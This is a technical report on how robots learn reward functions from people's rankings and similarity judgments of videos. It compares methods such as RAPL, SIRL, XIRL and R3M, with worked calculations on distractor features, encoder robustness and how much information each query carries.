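# Teaching robots which visual features matter from human rankings of videos

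## Why a robot's reward depends on what its encoder notices

Preference-based reward learning lets people train a robot without writing its goal as a formula. People watch short videos of the robot and say which behavior they prefer. A learning algorithm turns their answers into a *reward*, a number that scores the robot's current behavior, and training then changes the behavior to raise that number. When the robot works from a camera, the reward can depend only on what the robot's software extracts from the images, and the software may extract the wrong things. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed using people's answers to correct that extraction step, a method they named Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL).

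One of their simulated tasks shows the problem. A robot arm stands at a table that holds two rectangular blocks, four cubes and a marked goal region. The person wants the arm to push the two rectangular blocks to the goal together, instead of one at a time, and to leave the cubes alone. Some objects are red, some green and some the same blue as the goal region, but color has no bearing on what the person wants. A formula stands in for a real person's preferences:

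r = −max(d₁, d₂) − ‖p₁ − p₂‖ − 0.1 × (total distance the cubes have moved)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two blocks from the goal, and ‖p₁ − p₂‖ is the distance between the blocks. If both blocks are 30 cm from the goal and 5 cm apart, and no cube has moved, the score, in meters, is −0.35. If one block is at the goal and the other is still 30 cm away, the score is −0.60, so delivering only one block scores worse here than keeping both blocks close together away from the goal. The formula does not include color. The robot does not see this *ground-truth reward*. The researchers use it to answer questions for the simulated person and to check what the robot has learned.

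### Policies, rewards and encoders

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next, in this case a neural network (a large adjustable function that training fits to data). *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error: the robot acts, the reward scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward in total. Tian and colleagues have the policy maximize the expected value of

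Σ γᵗ r(f(oᵗ))

where oᵗ is the camera image at time t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Imitation learning* uses no reward and trains the policy to copy a person's demonstrated actions. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a review of more than 100 robotics papers, compares this approach with learning a reward. Imitation requires no model of how people judge behavior, but it reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes and transfers poorly to changed conditions. A learned reward is meant to capture why a behavior is desirable, so it can transfer better, but learning it requires large amounts of data and an assumption about how people choose.

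In the sum, f is the *encoder*, a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers called the image's *embedding*. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the encoder in the block-pushing experiments outputs 32. The reward is computed only from the embedding f(o), so two images with the same embedding must get the same reward. Only what the encoder keeps can influence the robot, and that can include the color of the blocks.

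Color here is a *distractor feature*, meaning it is visible in the image but does not affect what the person wants. Similarly, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) defines a distractor object as one that is in the scene but makes no difference to how the person wants the task done. The paper also distinguishes three faults in a robot's internal description of a task. The description can lack a feature that matters, include one that does not (such as a distractor), or represent a feature at the wrong level of generality. For instance, the robot might keep coffee away only from the laptop when the person means all electronics.

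### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that in some domains people compare two clips more easily than they give one clip a score. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and needed three to five seconds for an average answer. To get from choices to numbers the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

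P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards over the frames of clip A. The chance that one clip is chosen over another depends only on the difference between their sums. Equal sums give each clip a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring clip 73%, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the gap in points between two players to predict who wins in the same way.

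Training adjusts the reward network so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Each answer adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to that answer. If the network gives clip A a 73% chance and the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31; if the person chooses B, it is 1.31. The formula implies near certainty once two rewards are far apart, but people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, so Christiano and colleagues corrected it by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random.

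Their method uses a single network to map observations directly to a reward, which this report calls *direct reward prediction*. Tian and colleagues call it RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes learning the representation and the reward together as the dominant practice.

Such a network has to learn two things from the same answers: which features of the image matter, and how much each one adds to or subtracts from the reward. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that one comparison carries at most one bit of information, and any feature that happens to accompany the preferred clip can explain the choice. Their example is a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every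 comparison shows a large red box against a small blue one, a reward that depends on color alone gets every training answer right, but it may favor a small red box over a large blue one. More comparisons of this kind would not help, because they all fit both explanations. Hwang and colleagues built an image-based test on this pattern, with color and size perfectly correlated in training. When they swapped the colors, the accuracy of an ordinary preference-trained reward on the picking task fell from 0.833 to 0.167, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

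That test is deliberately harsh, and real collections of videos rarely tie a distractor so tightly to the right answer. But robot owners can supply only small sets of answers, which leave plenty of room for accidental correlations. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already made the same objection for robots that learn from numerical states instead of images. They argued that a robot easily ends up with spurious features when it tries to learn the features and the reward at once from answers meant to teach the whole reward.

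### Spending people's answers on the encoder

RAPL works in two stages. The first uses people's answers to train only the encoder. The second computes the reward with a fixed formula instead of learning a reward function. The encoder turns the robot's video and an *expert video*, a recording of preferred behavior, into embeddings, and the reward is the negative of the distance between them. This approach is based on older work on inferring rewards from demonstrations, which holds that the right reward makes the robot's behavior indistinguishable from the person's ideal behavior. If so, matching the expert is enough, provided that the match is on the features the person has in mind. Those features are unknown, so RAPL uses people's answers to learn them.

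The practical argument for using human feedback to train the encoder is that rankings take a long time to collect. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, an extended version of the 2023 paper, report that collecting 200 rankings for a single task on a physical robot took them about a day. They therefore use all the rankings to train the encoder, since the fixed distance requires none.

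Other methods divide encoder training and reward learning differently. SIRL first trains an encoder by asking people to pick the two most similar of three behaviors. It then trains a reward on top of that encoder from ordinary preference comparisons, so one encoder can serve several people who want different things. Kim and colleagues do nearly the reverse of RAPL. They train the encoder on unlabeled recordings, to predict how the robot's state will change from one step to the next, then freeze it and use people's good-or-bad labels only to fit the reward. Each user gives few labels, some of them wrong, and they want to keep those errors out of the encoder. This approach depends on the encoder keeping the features people care about without learning from any human judgments. That seems more likely in their experiments, where the inputs are the numerical states of simulated walking robots,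 than with camera images full of colored objects.

RAPL's split has two drawbacks. It needs expert videos, ten of them in the simulated experiments. Its reward is also a fixed distance, so it can't learn to put a low weight on a useless feature that the encoder passes along, as a reward learned from data can.

A small calculation shows what this means. Take an encoder that outputs just two numbers per image. One describes the background, and the encoder multiplies it by a factor w. The other describes the feature the task depends on, for example the gap between the two blocks. Let the cost of a frame be the squared distance between its embedding and that of the expert's frame, and let the reward be minus the cost. Now compare two frames:

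- The good frame matches the expert in the task feature, but its background differs by 3 units. Its cost is (3w)² = 9w².
- The bad frame has the expert's background, but it is off by 1 unit in the task feature. Its cost is 1² = 1.

The good frame gets a higher reward than the bad one only if 9w² < 1, so w must be below 1/3. With w = 1, the good frame gets −9 and the bad one −1, so reinforcement learning will steer the robot toward the bad behavior. Halving the background (w = 0.5) is not enough, since the good frame still gets −2.25. At w = 0.1, the good frame gets −0.09, which is higher than the bad frame's −1.

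So the encoder can still register the background, as long as it shrinks it enough relative to the task feature. How much is enough depends on how much the background varies. If the background can differ by 10 units instead of 3, w must fall below 0.1, so an encoder good enough for one kitchen can fail in a more cluttered one. The choice of videos to show people also matters. In this example, a person's preference for the good frame over the bad one pushes training to lower w. But if both frames differ from the expert's background by the same amount, the background adds equally to both costs, and the person's answer provides no information about w.

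### What it means for two representations to agree

Tian and colleagues turn this into a formal goal by way of comparisons. For an encoder f, collect every triple of videos (i, j, k) in which f places j closer to i than it places k:

S(f) = { (i, j, k) : d(f(i), f(j)) < d(f(i), f(k)) }

Here d is a distance between the embeddings of two whole videos. The person's own internal representation of what they see, h, yields a set S(h) in the same way. The *visual representation alignment problem* is to find the encoder f that minimizes ℓ(S(f), S(h)), where ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between the sets. In other words, the robot's ordering of which videos are alike should match the person's. In the calculation above, the person's set contains the triple (expert, good, bad), whereas the set for an encoder with w above 1/3 contains (expert, bad, good) instead.

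The definition adapts one from Sucholutsky and Griffiths's *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), which uses orderings to compare systems whose embeddings have different lengths and incompatible coordinates. Orderings are even more necessary for comparing a robot with a person, because we cannot read h directly as a list of numbers, but we can ask the person which of two videos is more like a third.

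Bobu, Peng and colleagues define alignment in another way:

alignment(f, h) = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀf(o) − h(o)‖² − λ · dim(f)

The sum runs over the situations the robot and the person might observe. F is the matrix that gives the best linear translation from the robot's embedding into the person's representation. The length of the embedding is dim(f), and λ sets how heavily that length counts. The first term penalizes an encoder for lacking something the person uses, and the second penalizes it for holding more than it needs. The translation must be linear so that fitting it takes few human labels. These terms cover three of the four properties Bobu and colleagues ask for: the representation should include everything relevant, exclude what is irrelevant and take little human effort to recover. The fourth is that people should be able to understand the representation.

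The two definitions give different results on the background example. A linear translation can multiply the background by zero, so under the second definition an encoder with w = 1 recovers the task feature perfectly and incurs only the penalty λ for one superfluous number. Under the first definition, the same encoder gets the triple wrong. The linear version therefore suits methods such as SIRL, which learn a reward on top of the encoder and can correct the weights there. With a fixed distance, no later step corrects the weights, so the ordering of triples, which is the stricter test, is also the more relevant one.

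The triple version can't be solved exactly, because h is inaccessible and there are infinitely many possible triples. RAPL approximates it, starting from an encoder already trained on large collections of ordinary images. A person ranks a limited number of video triples from most to least preferred, 150 in the main simulated experiments. RAPL treats each ranking as a similarity judgment, assuming that if the person prefers i to j and j to k, then j resembles i more than k does. Training adjusts the encoder by penalizing triples whose distances are in the wrong order. Optimal transport then matches the frames of the robot's video to those of an expert video so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible, and RAPL uses these distances to give each frame a reward. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on that reward, and the ground-truth formula is used to check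 whether the robot does what the simulated person wanted.

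## Choosing a starting encoder, and what self-supervised training leaves in it

RAPL starts from ResNet-18, a pre-trained network that classifies photographs. Tian and colleagues remove its final classification step and add one linear layer, which turns the network's 512 numbers into the 32 numbers of the embedding. People's rankings adjust only this last layer. A linear layer can enlarge, shrink and mix the 512 numbers, but it can't recover anything the frozen part of the network has discarded. It also can't suppress block color if the 512 numbers tangle color up with the gap between the blocks. The starting encoder therefore limits what the embedding can learn, however many rankings people provide.

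Most candidates are *self-supervised encoders*, which learn from images or video without human input about what matters in the scene. An encoder tends to keep whatever information lowers its training loss.

### What each objective keeps

The ImageNet encoders are the oldest candidates. They are not self-supervised, since people labeled the 1.2 million training photographs by category. Learning to classify trains an encoder to separate mugs from bowls but does little to make it record where the mug is. Training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph makes position even less useful for classification. In practice, the networks keep more information than the labels require. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which policies using frozen ImageNet features were competitive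 with policies given exact object positions on several simulated tasks.

MVP (Masked Visual Pretraining) trains a masked autoencoder to fill in hidden patches of images, using 4.5 million frames from ImageNet and videos of people handling objects. Because the loss is an error over pixels, large things count for more than small ones. If a poster covers 56 by 56 pixels and the gap between two blocks covers 10 by 10, the same error per pixel adds about 31 times as much to the loss for the poster (3,136 pixels against 100). The objective does not give the gap any extra weight for being the part that matters to the robot's task.

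Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, tried to correct for this. They wanted an encoder that captures how scenes change over time, focuses on objects and leaves out backgrounds, and they gave each aim its own term in the loss. Their data came from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video of people cooking, assembling things and so on, with a written description of each clip. The first term is *time-contrastive*. It takes three frames in order from one video, with embeddings z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a frame z′ from another video:

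loss = −log [ e^(−d(z₁,z₂)) / (e^(−d(z₁,z₂)) + e^(−d(z₁,z₃)) + e^(−d(z₁,z′))) ]

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss is lower when z₂ is close to z₁ and the other two embeddings are far away. If the three distances are 1, 2 and 3, the loss is 0.41. Increasing the distance to the other video's frame from 3 to 10 lowers it to 0.31. Any feature that differs between the videos can increase this distance, including the color of the kitchen wall, so this term favors encoders that keep the background.

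The other terms counteract that. One trains the encoder, together with a language network, to score how far a clip has got toward completing its description, such as putting an apple on a plate. Another, a sparsity penalty, shrinks numbers in the embedding toward zero if no other term uses them. But the penalty applies equally to numbers that describe the apple and numbers that describe the wall, and the time-contrastive term uses the wall. In an imitation learning test on 12 simulated tasks, policies using the full R3M encoder succeeded 62.4% of the time. Removing the sparsity penalty reduced that to 59.4%, and removing the language term reduced it to 53.2%. The language term therefore contributed the most, but the descriptions it uses say what the person in the video did, and rarely how someone would like it done.

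Nair and colleagues tested R3M only as an input to policies and left its use as a reward to future work. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, set out to make the embedding distance itself usable as a reward. Their method, Value-Implicit Pre-training, treats each Ego4D clip as someone trying to reach the clip's last frame. An imaginary reward of −1 applies at every step until that frame arrives, and training makes the distance between a frame's embedding and the last frame's embedding approximate the discounted number of steps remaining:

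distance to goal ≈ 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.98, a frame 10 steps from the end should lie about 9.1 units from the last frame, and a frame 50 steps from the end about 31.8. The robot's reward for a step is how much the step reduces the distance to a picture of the goal. Ma and colleagues found that the encoders already used for policies made poor rewards. With a standard planning algorithm, VIP's reward solved about 30% of their simulated tasks. A larger search budget raised that to about 45%. The other encoders did worse with the larger budget because the planner found plans that earned reward without doing the task.

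### Measuring progress with TCC and XIRL

VIP learns about progress from one video at a time. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) introduced TCC, which compares two videos of the same activity. If the encoder represents progress well, it should place the moment a hand first touches the bottle in one video near the same moment in the other, whatever the bottles look like.

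Training tests this by going from one video to the other and back. Take frame t of the first video, with embedding uₜ, and let v₁, v₂, … be the embeddings of the second video's frames. The first step computes a blend ṽ of the second video's frames, in which nearer frames weigh more:

ṽ = Σₖ αₖ vₖ, where αₖ = exp(−‖uₜ − vₖ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖uₜ − vₘ‖²)

The second step returns to the first video and uses the same kind of weights to compute the expected frame number μ:

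μ = Σₖ βₖ k, where βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖ṽ − uₘ‖²)

The loss is (μ − t)², the squared error between the frame where the round trip ended and the frame where it began. Dwibedi and colleagues also divide by the variance of the weights β and penalize a wide spread, but *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses only the squared error.

Suppose two videos have three frames each, and the frames' embeddings are the single numbers 0, 2 and 4 in both. A round trip from frame 1 to the other video and back ends at μ = 1.02, and the loss is 0.0004. If the encoder gives every frame the same embedding, the trip ends at the average frame position, μ = 2, and the loss is 1. To get a low loss, the encoder therefore has to keep something that changes as the task advances.

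A feature that stays constant within each video has no effect on this loss. Suppose the encoder adds a second number for color, with value a in every frame of the first video and b in every frame of the second. Each squared distance between the videos then grows by (a − b)². This multiplies the top and bottom of every α by the same factor, which cancels, and the same happens in every β. TCC therefore neither favors nor removes such features, whereas R3M's time-contrastive term favors features that tell videos apart.

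XIRL (Cross-embodiment Inverse Reinforcement Learning) turns the trained encoder into a reward. It averages the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstration videos to get a goal embedding g, and scores the current image by its distance from g:

r = −(1/κ) ‖f(o) − g‖²

The constant κ is the average distance between the demonstrations' first frames and g, and it keeps the rewards in a range that suits reinforcement learning. Any color information left in the embedding affects the reward. If the encoder captures the color of the block in the gripper, and most demonstrators happened to move red blocks, g is biased toward red and the robot gets a higher reward for picking up a red one.

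Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three objects into a zone. Policies trained on XIRL's reward learned the task with less practice than policies trained on several alternatives, including a reward based on distances in an ImageNet encoder with no further training. This is good evidence that progress is a useful reward when the person only cares about finishing the task. But *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) points out that the average of the last frames is a reliable goal only if the demonstrators finished the task.

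### Why progress leaves out how a task is done

Many preferences concern the route to the goal. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulated tasks, the person wants an object pushed to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. The ground-truth reward is

r = −d − 2 × (1 if the object is too close to the zone, otherwise 0)

where d is the object's distance from the goal. Compare two frames in which the object is 0.5 from the goal, one of them inside the zone. The ground-truth rewards are −2.5 and −0.5. If the embedding holds only progress, and progress here means getting nearer to the goal, the frames have the same embedding and get the same reward.

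Reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to push straight through the zone, which is the wrong route. If the learned reward at each step is minus the fraction of the journey remaining, pushing straight through takes 10 steps and gives a total reward of −4.5, while a detour around the zone takes 14 steps and gives −6.5.

This can happen even though every demonstrator avoided the zone. If no video enters the zone, TCC has no frames from inside it to place, and it can align the videos in time without the encoder registering the zone's edge. In the task of pushing two blocks together, the final frames look the same whether the blocks arrived together or one at a time, so the goal embedding can't distinguish the two cases.

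XIRL's results show a mild version of the problem. In a drawer-opening task, a robot arm that collided with the drawer instead of opening it still earned partial reward for moving toward the drawer, while the task's own reward stayed at zero. Zakka and colleagues present this partial reward as an advantage, which it is for a robot that has not yet learned to reach the drawer. It becomes a fault when the person objects to the approach itself. Tian and colleagues found that a TCC encoder, even after training on 500 demonstrations, gave high rewards to videos the simulated person disliked.

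### When irrelevant things move

The distractors so far have mostly stood still. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) studied moving ones. They divide what the camera records into the agent's state, which its actions affect, and *exogenous noise*, which changes over time whatever the agent does. In their example, a robot walks along a pavement and the geese wandering past are exogenous noise.

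Misra and colleagues prove that, without exogenous noise, two common ways of training an encoder on video alone can recover the agent's state and support efficient reinforcement learning afterwards. One method predicts future frames, and the other judges whether two frames come from the same sequence. The result still holds when the video contains random flicker that is independent from one frame to the next.

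They prove that with exogenous noise, training on video alone can fail no matter how much video there is. If a method trains an encoder on video and then freezes it, and the encoder has at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) distinct outputs, then there is some environment in which the resulting policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, regardless of how much video or practice it gets. For ε = 0.01, this covers every encoder with up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) distinct outputs. An algorithm that learns from actions as well as images can solve the same environment efficiently.

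The proof relies on the fact that video without actions doesn't show which moving things the robot controls. Misra and colleagues give the example of an image of many identical mazes, each with a figure moving in it, where the agent controls only one figure. If there are nine mazes with ten possible positions each, the agent only needs to know which of ten positions its own figure is in. An encoder that can't tell which maze is the agent's has to keep the positions of all nine figures, which have 10⁹ possible combinations.

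This theorem is a worst-case result for encoders whose outputs come from a finite list and feed a policy. It does not carry over directly to RAPL, whose encoder outputs continuous numbers and feeds a distance. In experiments closer to practice, Misra and colleagues overlaid ten colored diamonds, which moved along predictable paths, on the images of a simple navigation game and two versions of a shooting game. Temporal contrastive encoders failed completely, probably because the diamonds alone reveal whether two frames belong to the same sequence, so the encoder can lower its loss without representing the agent. Encoders that predicted future frames still supported learning, though much less well in the navigation game, and they got worse as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, gave unpredictable results.

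R3M's time-contrastive term allows the same shortcut, but its language term adds information that Misra and colleagues' encoders lacked. TCC may be less prone to it, because geese that wander differently in each video don't help align the videos. A shadow that moves the same way in every video would help, so TCC could well keep it. Misra and colleagues did not test TCC.

The method that held up best in those experiments, ACRO, uses recordings with action labels and trains the encoder to predict which action the agent took between two frames. The diamonds don't help with that prediction, so the encoder can drop them. Robot owners usually have such recordings, which makes action labels a readily available alternative to human rankings. However, action labels favor features the robot controls, which aren't necessarily the ones people care about. A robot can knock a sponge across the counter,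 so ACRO encourages the encoder to keep the sponge's position even if the owner doesn't mind where it ends up. A fixed off-limits zone helps little in predicting the robot's actions, so ACRO gives the encoder little incentive to keep it, though the owner may care about it a great deal.

### Encoders under changed lighting, textures and objects

Burns and colleagues ran the broadest independent test among these studies. They froze 15 encoders and trained small policy networks on top of each to imitate ten demonstrations per task, across ten simulated tasks such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They then changed the lighting, changed the textures of objects and surfaces, or added one, three or nine household objects to the scene, and reran the policies without further training. With three random seeds and two camera angles, this came to 60 policies per encoder and about 9,000 simulated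 evaluations in all.

In the scenes used for training, R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard ImageNet encoders. When the scenes changed, the order reversed. The best encoder designed for robot manipulation ranked seventh of the 15. An ImageNet classifier built as a *vision transformer*, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, outperformed both R3M and MVP. The success rate of one small version of MVP fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. R3M and VIP had trained on more relevant data, images of people doing everyday activities, and on over three times as many images as the ImageNet encoders, but neither difference helped.

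The alterations that researchers make to images during training seem to matter more. Burns and colleagues list them for each encoder:

| Encoder | Training images | Alterations during training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 1.2 million photographs | random crops, mirroring |
| MVP | 4.5 million photographs and video frames | none |
| R3M | 4.3 million video frames | random crops |
| VIP | 4.3 million video frames | random crops |
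| DINO | 1.2 million photographs | several crops, color changes, blur, inverted brightness |
| MoCo-v3 | 1.2 million photographs | resizing, mirroring, color changes, grayscale, blur, inverted brightness |

DINO outperformed all three manipulation encoders after the changes in every condition except one, the added objects in one of the two simulators. DINO and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised methods that train an encoder to give similar embeddings to differently altered copies of one photograph. If one copy has shifted colors and the other doesn't, the encoder can match them only by giving color less weight. These encoders therefore reflect a human judgment about what is irrelevant, but the researchers made it once, in advance, for everybody. That judgment suits someone who doesn't care about the color of the blocks, but it works against someone who wants plates stacked by color, one of Tian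 and colleagues' examples of a kitchen preference.

Burns and colleagues also looked for a quick way to predict which encoders would keep working when the scene changed. For vision transformers, the best predictor was how well the network's attention, the weights it places on different patches, traced the outlines of objects, which it had not been trained to do. They measured this with the Jaccard index, the area shared by the attention map and the true object divided by the total area the two cover. A map that covers 80 pixels of a 100-pixel object and 20 pixels outside it scores 80/120, or 0.67. The encoders with the highest scores also kept the highest success rates as the number of added objects grew. Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor.

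On a physical robot, after the lighting and the screwdriver's position had changed, a policy starting from MoCo-v3 picked up the screwdriver in four of ten attempts, and one starting from MVP failed in all ten. With so few attempts, this is only weak evidence that MoCo-v3 is the better starting encoder.

### The case for skipping human answers

These results support the objection that RAPL's human rankings may add little if some general encoders already separate objects from their surroundings and largely ignore lighting and clutter.

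Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulate by Seeing*, adjusted a pre-trained encoder on video sequences that people had collected, with no rankings, and used distances in it to choose a real robot's actions. Their method succeeded 70% of the time at picking up and placing objects, against 50% for a policy trained to copy demonstrations. Huo, Ding and colleagues, in *Human-oriented Representation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, add human knowledge without asking each owner anything, by training existing encoders further on perceptual skills that most tasks need, such as detecting hands. They report better policies from R3M, MVP and a third encoder, EgoVLP.

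The objection is strongest for backgrounds, but outlining every object on the counter does not determine which ones matter, whether the robot should push the blocks together, or whether it should keep away from the espresso machine. A picture of the end state can express the goal of Wang and colleagues' pick-and-place task and of VIP's tasks, so neither study tests preferences about the route. Burns and colleagues did not test rewards. A policy network, unlike a fixed distance, can learn to give a useless feature little weight, although it won't learn this from demonstrations in which the feature never varies. Ma and colleagues' results show that an encoder can work well for policies and still produce a bad reward.

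Newer encoders are not always better. DINOv2 succeeded DINO and was trained on 142 million images, but the small version that Burns and colleagues tested did worse than DINO both before and after the changes. All the encoders compared here date from 2023 or earlier. R3M is still a standard reference, and the 2025 survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* uses it as the example of general-purpose features learned from video. Later encoders may ignore clutter much better, but doing well as a policy input would not show that distances between their features make a good reward.

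### What to check before choosing

A practitioner can test most of this in an afternoon, before collecting any rankings. RAPL uses rankings to train only a linear layer, so the first thing to check is whether the frozen network still contains the features the person cares about. This takes a few dozen images with known values, such as the measured gap between the two blocks, and a linear fit from the network's activations to those values. If the fit fails on images it was not trained on, more rankings will not help, and it is better to switch encoders or train more of the network's layers.

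The next step is to film the scene with the robot still while people walk past, the light changes and someone moves irrelevant objects. Any movement of the embedding during that recording comes from distractors. That distance can then be compared with how far the embedding moves when the task changes by the smallest amount the person would mind, such as pulling the blocks 5 cm apart. If the distractors move the embedding by 4 units and the 5 cm gap moves it by 1, training has to shrink the distractors' effect more than fourfold relative to the gap's before the reward ranks those frames correctly.

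It also helps to compare the alterations used in training with the owner's preferences. If color matters to the owner, an encoder trained to treat recolored copies as the same image is a risky start, even if it did well in the robustness tests. The last check is to score two videos that both finish the task, only one of them in the way the owner likes. If the starting encoder already ranks several such pairs with varied distractors correctly, the owner may not need to collect rankings.

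## Choosing what to ask people: similarity queries or rankings

RAPL asks people to rank three videos from best to worst. SIRL asks them which two of three behaviors are most alike, regardless of which they prefer. Both kinds of answer become the same kind of training example, in which the encoder should place one behavior closer to a second than to a third. But an encoder learns different things from the two questions, and the choice between them depends on how many different preferences the encoder has to support.

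### How much one answer can convey

The most information an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers:

| Question | Possible answers | Most information | Per video watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two videos is better? | 2 | 1 bit | 0.50 bits |
| How do three videos rank? | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Which two of three are most alike? | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.53 bits |

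An answer gives the maximum information only if every possible answer was equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a comparison in which either video is equally likely to be chosen gives about 0.71 bits.

Similarity answers may lose much more information. According to *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), people agreed only 67.22% of the time when they picked the odd one out of three images, which amounts to picking the two most alike. If each question had one correct answer, people gave it at that rate, and their errors fell equally on the other two options, each answer would carry about 0.34 bits instead of 1.58. This estimate is pessimistic, because two people can disagree and each be consistent. The agreement rate also comes from still images and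 could be quite different for videos of a robot arm.

Training doesn't use all the information in a ranking either. RAPL's loss takes the best video as a reference point and scores only whether the middle video or the worst one is nearer to it. This comparison has two outcomes, so at most one of the ranking's 2.58 bits trains the encoder directly, and the rest only determines which video is the reference. SIRL's loss uses the whole similarity answer. The higher capacity of rankings is therefore not a good reason to prefer them.

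### Two videos can be equally good without being alike

Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee past a laptop. Its owner wants the mug far from the laptop and close to the table, and cares equally about a centimeter of each. The merit of a video is then the mug's distance from the laptop minus its height above the table:

| Video | Distance from laptop | Height above table | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|
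| A | 40 cm | 30 cm | 10 |
| B | 20 cm | 10 cm | 10 |
| C | 30 cm | 30 cm | 0 |

The owner likes A and B equally and C less. Whichever of A and B comes first in the ranking, RAPL's training moves the two closer together relative to C. If asked which two videos are most alike, the owner would naturally pick A and C, because they differ by 10 cm in one feature, while A and B differ by 20 cm in both.

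Suppose the kitchen fills with smoke, and the owner now wants the mug held high. A and C are then equally good, and B is worse. An encoder that learned to place A and B together no longer represents the difference in height between them, which the new reward depends on. An encoder trained on similarity answers still represents it, so a new reward on top of the same encoder can use it.

Rankings can lead an encoder to reduce each video to a single number. If each video is treated as one point, an encoder that outputs only the video's merit satisfies every ranking that owner could give, because when i scores above j and j above k, i's score is always closer to j's than to k's. The rankings therefore don't require the encoder to represent distance and height separately.

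Ties are another problem, since someone who must order two equally good videos has to pick arbitrarily. Tian and colleagues reduced ties in simulation by building a set of videos whose ground-truth rewards were spread roughly evenly, but nobody knows the rewards in advance when a real person ranks the videos.

### How SIRL learns from similarity answers

Bobu and colleagues ask for the closest pair out of three because people judge relative similarity more reliably than absolute similarity. A yes-or-no question about two behaviors would also leave each person to decide how similar counts as similar. Call the chosen pair P₁ and P₂ and the remaining behavior N. The loss for one answer is

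max(d(P₁,P₂) − d(P₁,N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂,P₁) − d(P₂,N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings and α is a margin, the amount by which N should be farther away. The loss has two terms because neither member of the pair is a natural reference point.

For example, let the embeddings be single numbers, with P₁ at 0, P₂ at 2 and N at 3, and let α be 1. The squared distances are 4 between P₁ and P₂, 9 between P₁ and N, and 1 between P₂ and N. The first term is max(4 − 9 + 1, 0) = 0, since N is already far enough from P₁. The second is max(4 − 1 + 1, 0) = 4, so training pulls P₂ toward P₁ and away from N.

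SIRL's input is a *state vector*, a list of numbers such as positions and angles, and not an image. Bobu and colleagues tested it in two simulated worlds, each with four true features that the robot had to discover:

- In GridRobot, a path crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one, past two obstacles and a laptop. The input has 19 numbers, and the true features are the distances to the three objects and the size of the robot's final angle.
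- In JacoRobot, a robot arm with seven joints moves over a table near a laptop and a person. The input has 2,037 numbers (21 time steps of 97 numbers each). The true features are the hand's height above the table, how upright it is, its horizontal distance from the laptop, and its distance from the person, with passing in front of the person counted as closer than passing beside them.

The encoder turns each path into six numbers. A simulated person answers similarity queries by computing the four true features of each path and picking the closest pair.

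Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with a network with random weights, an autoencoder that learned from the paths without any human answers, and encoders trained on preference comparisons. The preference comparisons came from either one simulated person who weighted all the features equally or 10 or 50 people with different wishes. SIRL and the preference-trained encoders received equal numbers of answers, from 100 to 1,000.

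The researchers measured *feature prediction error* by freezing the encoder, fitting a linear regression from its six numbers to the four true features, and averaging the squared error on held-out paths. To measure *test preference accuracy*, they drew 20 new reward functions, each weighting the four features differently. For each, they trained a reward on top of the encoder with 10 to 190 comparisons and counted how many unseen comparisons it predicted correctly. Preference accuracy is the closer test of whether one encoder can serve several people.

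With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL beat every other encoder on both measures in both worlds. In GridRobot, 100 answers gave about the same preference accuracy as 1,000. In JacoRobot, with 100 answers, SIRL on its own did no better than random, and SIRL that started from the autoencoder only matched the autoencoder. At 500 answers, SIRL began to pull ahead.

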